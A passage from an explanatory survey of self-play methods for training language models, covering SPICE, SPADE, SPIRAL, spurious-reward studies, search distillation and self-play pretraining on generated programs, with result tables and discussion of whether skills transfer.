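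If w is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

exp(−(w(1 − w) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The proposer's reward is 1 when four of the eight attempts at its question are right, 0.37 when one is right and 0.04 when none are. A badly formatted question carries a penalty of 0.1. Given a passage about the solar system, the proposer first asked for the Moon's diameter, which the text states. Later in training, it used the same passage to invent an alien moon that causes perfect eclipses and asked how far away the aliens' star must be.

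The researchers ran the earlier methods themselves on the same four starting models and averaged the results over mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Questions from a stronger model | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
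| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

In a separate comparison on the smaller Qwen3 model, SPICE raised the score from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without. The documents therefore account for about two fifths of the gain, and the closed part of the loop accounts for the rest.

The proposer's reward mattered about as much. SPICE scored 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward in place of its own, and 43.6 with R-Zero's. But when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward like R-Zero's, validation accuracy fell by 2%, so a reward that helps in one system may not help in another.

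People still choose the documents, write the instructions and supply the program that compares answers. The choice of documents affects the result, since training on mathematical texts alone gave the best mathematics scores and training on general texts alone gave the best general scores. The check on proposed questions is also fairly weak. It tests whether a question has the right format but not whether the proposer understood the passage, so if the proposer misreads the passage, the answer key will be wrong.

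### SPADE: a model that writes whole environments

SPICE varies the questions, but every task is still a single question with a single answer. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the environment as well. In one role, the model writes a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each action, and decides the reward. This lets it invent the rules, which PAIRED's adversary could not do. In the other role, the model acts in that environment.

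The designer also writes a hint for each environment, which may describe a strategy but not give the exact answer. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the designer's regret is

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it.

The agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's second learner. In one audio-tuning task, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. As in PAIRED, regret is about 0 when an environment is either impossible or already mastered.

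If the reward were regret alone, a game of guessing a secret could score highly when the hint narrows the guess, yet teach the agent nothing. Regret makes up only 40% of the actual reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins without the hint and is highest for win rates between 40% and 60%, so a game the agent almost never wins without the hint gets a much lower reward.

Each new environment starts from one of 15,000 documents. The designer also receives earlier environments that had high regret. In the main experiment, it wrote 24 new games every four training steps, for 400 steps. The table shows the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles.

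| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE with two categories of skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| SPADE with an untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE, a set of hand-made environments with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |

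Without documents, the designer's games became nearly identical, and at one point it wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. But documents alone were not enough. An untrained designer with documents made games as varied as those of full SPADE, yet the agent ended up worse than before training. That version also lacked the memory, so it is unclear whether the agent got worse because the designer was untrained or because the memory was missing.

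Scores rose most on the puzzles, by 6 to 18 points, and by about 1 point on each of two mathematics competitions. When the designer wrote simulated software tools instead of games, the model improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of using such tools over several steps, but only from 49.0 to 52.6 on another test, τ²-bench. People had instructed the designer to produce the general type of task found in these tests, but had not shown it any test questions.

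Liu and colleagues also supplied the documents, the six categories of skill, the target win rate, the checks each program runs, and the learning algorithm. They expect the model's ability to remain a limit, because the designer can't write an environment more complex than it can express in code. SPADE's scores, like those of SPICE, measure success in single attempts, so they cannot show whether the agent now solves problems that the starting model would fail to solve even in hundreds of tries.

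## Whether skills learned in self-play carry over to other tasks

Self-play can produce general ability only if practice at one task helps with very different ones, for example if playing poker improves algebra. SPICE and SPADE, however, trained language models on questions and small programs fairly similar to the tests used to measure the results. The hide-and-seek agents gained little even on new tasks with the same boxes and controls, and XLand's agents carried their skills only to other games in the same simulated world.

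### Sutskever's two views

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made perhaps the most ambitious case for self-play. In an email from OpenAI's early years, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, he called self-play among several agents "magical". He argued that equally matched agents always give each other the right level of challenge, however clever they become, because they can win only by outsmarting one another. Since this would be as true of superintelligent machines as it is of children, he argued, intelligence could grow without bound. He also pointed out that a game with simple rules can demand an immensely complex strategy.

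*An observation on self-play* describes a 2017 talk in which Sutskever compared self-play to human evolution. He suggested that once early humans lived in complex groups, the main threat to their survival was "less the lion and more the other humans", and slightly cleverer individuals rose within the group. In self-play, opponents likewise become most of the environment, and agents learn more from one another than from their surroundings.

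By November 2025 he was more doubtful. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that self-play had interested him because it could create models using computing power and no data. But he said its old form, in which agents competed against each other, was "too narrow". He considered it useful for developing skills in negotiation, conflict and strategy, along with certain social skills.

The two views can be reconciled, because the email is about how hard the challenge gets and the interview is about which skills it exercises. An equal opponent keeps a game difficult, but a Go player who faces ever better opponents only gets better at Go. If the evolutionary theory is right, rivalry among humans had wider effects because people could compete through language, tools, alliances and much else.

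Sutskever still saw uses for related methods. He mentioned debate, pairing a model that writes proofs with one that checks them, and using language models as judges with an incentive to find mistakes. He also thought competition might make AI systems more varied. He said models from different companies resemble each other because they learn from much the same data, but an agent that sees a rival's approach has a reason to try a different one. Whether it has that reason depends on the scoring rule. If every agent earns 1 for a correct answer whatever the others do, they should all pick the most promising approach.

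### Easy paths and hard paths to general intelligence

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out two hypotheses about how much the choice of environment matters. The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general agents greatly outperform narrow ones and training can produce them through a series of small improvements. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, because general intelligence might bring little extra reward, or might bring a lot but be hard to reach because training gets stuck on narrow tricks first.

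Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. People had expected chess to require general intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do little else. Ngo argued that human evolution doesn't show that general intelligence arises easily, even though nobody designed our environment to produce it. Only beings whose environment produced general intelligence can ask the question, so they would see a success however rare it was. He also listed features of human life that may have helped, such as large groups, dexterous fingers, voices, long childhoods and teaching. If general intelligence required all of them together, a designer would have trouble finding a substitute.

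One critic objected that environments were not holding the field back. The critic argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, that researchers still could not solve all the Atari games they had, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not gone through all its training text even once. Ngo accepted that this weakened any claim about the present, but he was more concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and much better algorithms would know what to train on.

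GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said this made him think that designing the environment might not be so hard. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought, but he was still unsure whether GPT-3 could reason, and he thought text prediction might level off before producing general intelligence.

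Later language models give more evidence that broad skills can be learned without recreating the conditions of human evolution. They still start from text prediction, usually followed by reinforcement learning, and a single model can now write software, solve competition mathematics and play unfamiliar board games. But this is one success, and its training environment was unusual because it consisted of text that people had written about almost everything. It does not show that many environments would produce such broad skills, and a model trained from scratch on Go still learns only to play Go.

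Skills learned in self-play carry over to other tasks more easily when training starts from a pretrained model, because the game can strengthen reasoning the model already has and does not have to create general ability from nothing.

### Three small games and eight reasoning tests

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (the three-card game in Kujur's experiments) and a simple negotiation game. On each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move. One network played both sides, with an instruction identifying which player it was. Rewards came only at the end of the game, when the winner got 1 and the loser −1.

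The two seats are not equally good, which can mislead the learner. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the result, b, for each seat in each game, and trains on

A = R − b,

where R is the result. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4. A win from that seat then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, while a win from the second seat counts as 1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on general reasoning fell.

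Liu and colleagues trained the models for 400 steps, then gave them six mathematics tests and two tests of broader knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating expert games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion parameters | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 base, 8 billion | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
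| OctoThinker base, 8 billion | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for the three base models, which had no instruction training, and small for the two models that had already been through further training. Most of the smaller Qwen3 model's gain came from Kuhn poker alone. It reached 43.4 after playing only that game, and the other two games added just 1.1 points. Kuhn poker is so small that it more likely drew out something the model could already do than taught it competition mathematics.

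Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to search 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions for three reasoning habits that might have carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, expected-value calculation in 78% and 28%, and pattern spotting in 35% and 45%. Working through cases is useful in both poker and algebra, so it is plausible that the habit carried over. But any training that makes a model reason at greater length would probably increase all three habits in both games and mathematics.

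### Which game helped with which skill

Liu and colleagues chose noughts and crosses for spatial reasoning, poker for probability and negotiation for strategy. They trained a separate model on each game and tested it on a new game that seemed to need the same skill.

| Specialist | New game | Win rate against the other two specialists | Win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Snake | 56.0% | 28.1% |
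| Kuhn poker | Pig Dice | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Negotiation | Truth and Deception | 55.8% | 82.8% |

Each specialist did best at the game meant to suit it, but the differences nearly disappeared against an outside opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Against Gemini, the three specialists won 26.4–28.1% of games at Snake, 97.6–98.8% at Pig Dice, and 79.9–82.8% at Truth and Deception. The negotiation specialist lost almost every game of Pig Dice to the other specialists but beat Gemini 98.6% of the time. Most of what the specialists learned was therefore common to all three.

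Some of what the model learned in self-play may have been how to reply with a legal move. Before training, it did worse than random play at noughts and crosses (17.5% against 24.5%) and at Kuhn poker (21.5% against 31.3%), probably because many of its replies contained no legal move. The instruction-trained version of the model, which had no self-play, won 57.6% of games on average across the six games, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on all three games.

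### Copies compared with fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. A model that played only against random moves collapsed. Models that played against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first, then levelled off below the self-play model on both games and reasoning tests. The win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a copy from 16 steps earlier.

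Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner can exploit the static habits of a fixed opponent but has to reason against one that adapts. The need for fairly even odds explains the slow start against Gemini. A lack of variety in the opponent's play explains the plateau better than uneven odds do, since a model that wins 62.5% of its games still learns plenty from the results.

### Models that improve under random rewards

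Reinforcement learning can raise a model's mathematics scores even when the reward contains no information about mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
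| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards usually failed on other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models barely improved or got worse unless the reward was informative. Even on the Qwen model, the benefit mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

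Training changed the model's style. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share to over 90%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, a 90% share would have raised the score to 57.6%, which accounts for only about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so the model must also have improved in other ways.

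In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how rewards assigned by coin flip can push a model in a particular direction. They point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit, which would be above 100%. Clipping therefore blocks some of the random pushes that favour rare tokens and none that favour common ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

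*Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out two rival explanations. The model may have seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Alternatively, random rewards may harm stronger models less because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The studies used different prompts, models and settings, and the question remains open.

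*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised problems cannot fully explain the improvement. The study compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, when its training had moved on to selected, task-focused data. Both learned from exactly the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The later version's gains also varied far more from run to run.

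The wording of the prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

### What this means for SPIRAL

In SPIRAL, too, a pretrained model reasons and then gives a marked answer. The largest gains were on Qwen models and on OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training. Almost any reward might help models like these, and the same doubt applies to R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) and other methods tested mainly on Qwen.

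Other evidence suggests that the games mattered. SPIRAL's objective does not include clipping, so clipping does not explain its gains. Scores also rose on tests outside mathematics, and the Llama model improved slightly. Liu and colleagues argue that spurious rewards are ruled out because training against random opponents failed and training against fixed ones produced smaller gains. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a player who faces random moves still wins by playing well, which makes the reward easy to earn but not random.

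A direct test would keep SPIRAL's games, prompts and number of updates and change one thing at a time.

| Change | What an equally large gain would mean |
|---|---|
| A coin flip decides who gets the reward | Winning the games did not matter |
| Any legal, properly formatted move earns the reward | The model mainly learned how to answer |
| No training, but worked examples in the prompt | Better prompting could replace the training |
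| The usual training, but tests written after the model's data ended | Memorised test problems do not explain the gain |

The experiments would need many runs and several model families, because a single lucky run can show a huge gain. They would also need the prompt comparison. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that omitting the usual instruction to box the final answer can considerably shift a Qwen-Math model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no extra training.

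### Learning from the search of a game program

A later experiment, in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), includes a control of this kind. Small game programs related to MuZero learned four board games through self-play, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The experiment then used records of their search to train a language model. Each record showed the chosen move, an alternative, a likely reply and where each line of play led. During training, only a frozen copy of the model received the record, and the learner adjusted its own answers towards what the copy would have written.

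The control used records from a simple player that followed fixed rules and did no search. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based player | Self-play search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion parameters | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
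| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The base model got 9.8 of the 12.5 points without any search or self-play. The expert's skill added at most 2.7 points for that model and hardly anything for the others.

Getting better at games did not reliably improve mathematics. With thinking on, the larger Qwen3 model's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 53.7% to 62.7%, but its mathematics score stayed the same. The Llama model also won slightly more games but did no better at mathematics. The variety of rules may matter more than the strength of the expert. When the smaller Qwen3 model trained on 50 sets of rules for the same number of steps, its mathematics average reached 39.2.

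### Pretraining on programs instead of text

All these experiments start from a model already trained on a great deal of human writing, so it is hard to tell which skills it learned in self-play and which it already had. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoid this problem by starting from random weights and never training on natural data. Their approach comes close to the idea that first attracted Sutskever to self-play, making a model from computing power alone.

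Two networks of the same design, a generator and a learner, train together. The generator writes short programs in a tiny language whose instructions move along a tape of numbers, change the numbers, repeat steps, and read or print bytes. The language is universal, meaning that it could express any computation with unlimited time and memory. Every string of instructions is a valid program. The learner sees only the programs' output and learns to predict each next byte.

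Rewarding the generator for difficult output would fail, because random bytes are as difficult as possible and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare two directions of change in the learner's weights. The reward for a program with output y is

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|,

where ∇L(y) is the slope of the learner's error on that output, θ_now is its present weights and θ_half is its weights from halfway through training so far. P adjusts for the step size of each weight. Output that the learner has mastered gives a slope near zero. Random output gives a slope that points nowhere in particular. The reward is high when a program still has something to teach and the lesson extends what the learner has been learning.

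Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs. The generated data also became steadily richer during training, as measured by its epiplexity, unlike Absolute Zero's tasks.

The researchers then tested the learner on natural data without further training. They measured its performance in bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing evenly among all 256 values scores 8. These results are for models with 1 million parameters.

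| Test data | Random programs | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

This is real transfer, since the learner had never encountered text or music. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in each round made the results worse, so it matters which program gets which reward. But on text, the shuffled version kept about three quarters of the improvement over random programs, so some of the benefit must come from other parts of the system, perhaps from reusing and mutating old programs.

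The results are still much worse than those of ordinary pretraining. Language models trained on text need about 1 bit per byte or less, and a predictor that used only the character frequencies of English would need roughly 4.5 to 5. The small self-play learner has to infer even those frequencies from the passage it is given. Larger models in the study did better, but none had more than 25 million parameters.

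What does resemble ordinary pretraining is the rate of improvement. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss to

L = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that more computation cannot lower. For text, b was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in earlier work on natural data. Ten times the computation therefore removes about 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 10% to 20%. But the floor itself is probably much higher for self-play. The learner can pick up general patterns such as copying, counting and nesting, but not the vocabulary of English. The researchers also used text and DNA to choose training settings, though never to train the weights.

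Training with a generator of random grammars, which people had designed to produce nested structure, worked better than self-play for text and code, but self-play worked better for images, music and speech. Only the self-play learner could learn all six small tasks from examples in its input, including reversing a string and adding two numbers.

Self-play might be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model of 24.4 million parameters that started from self-play finished learning from audio after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, and from images after 421 million instead of 588 million. By the end, its advantage in accuracy had narrowed considerably. The self-play runs lasted up to 34 billion tokens, so a model trained for that long would have to be the starting point for about 200 audio or image training runs before the tokens saved exceeded those used in self-play.
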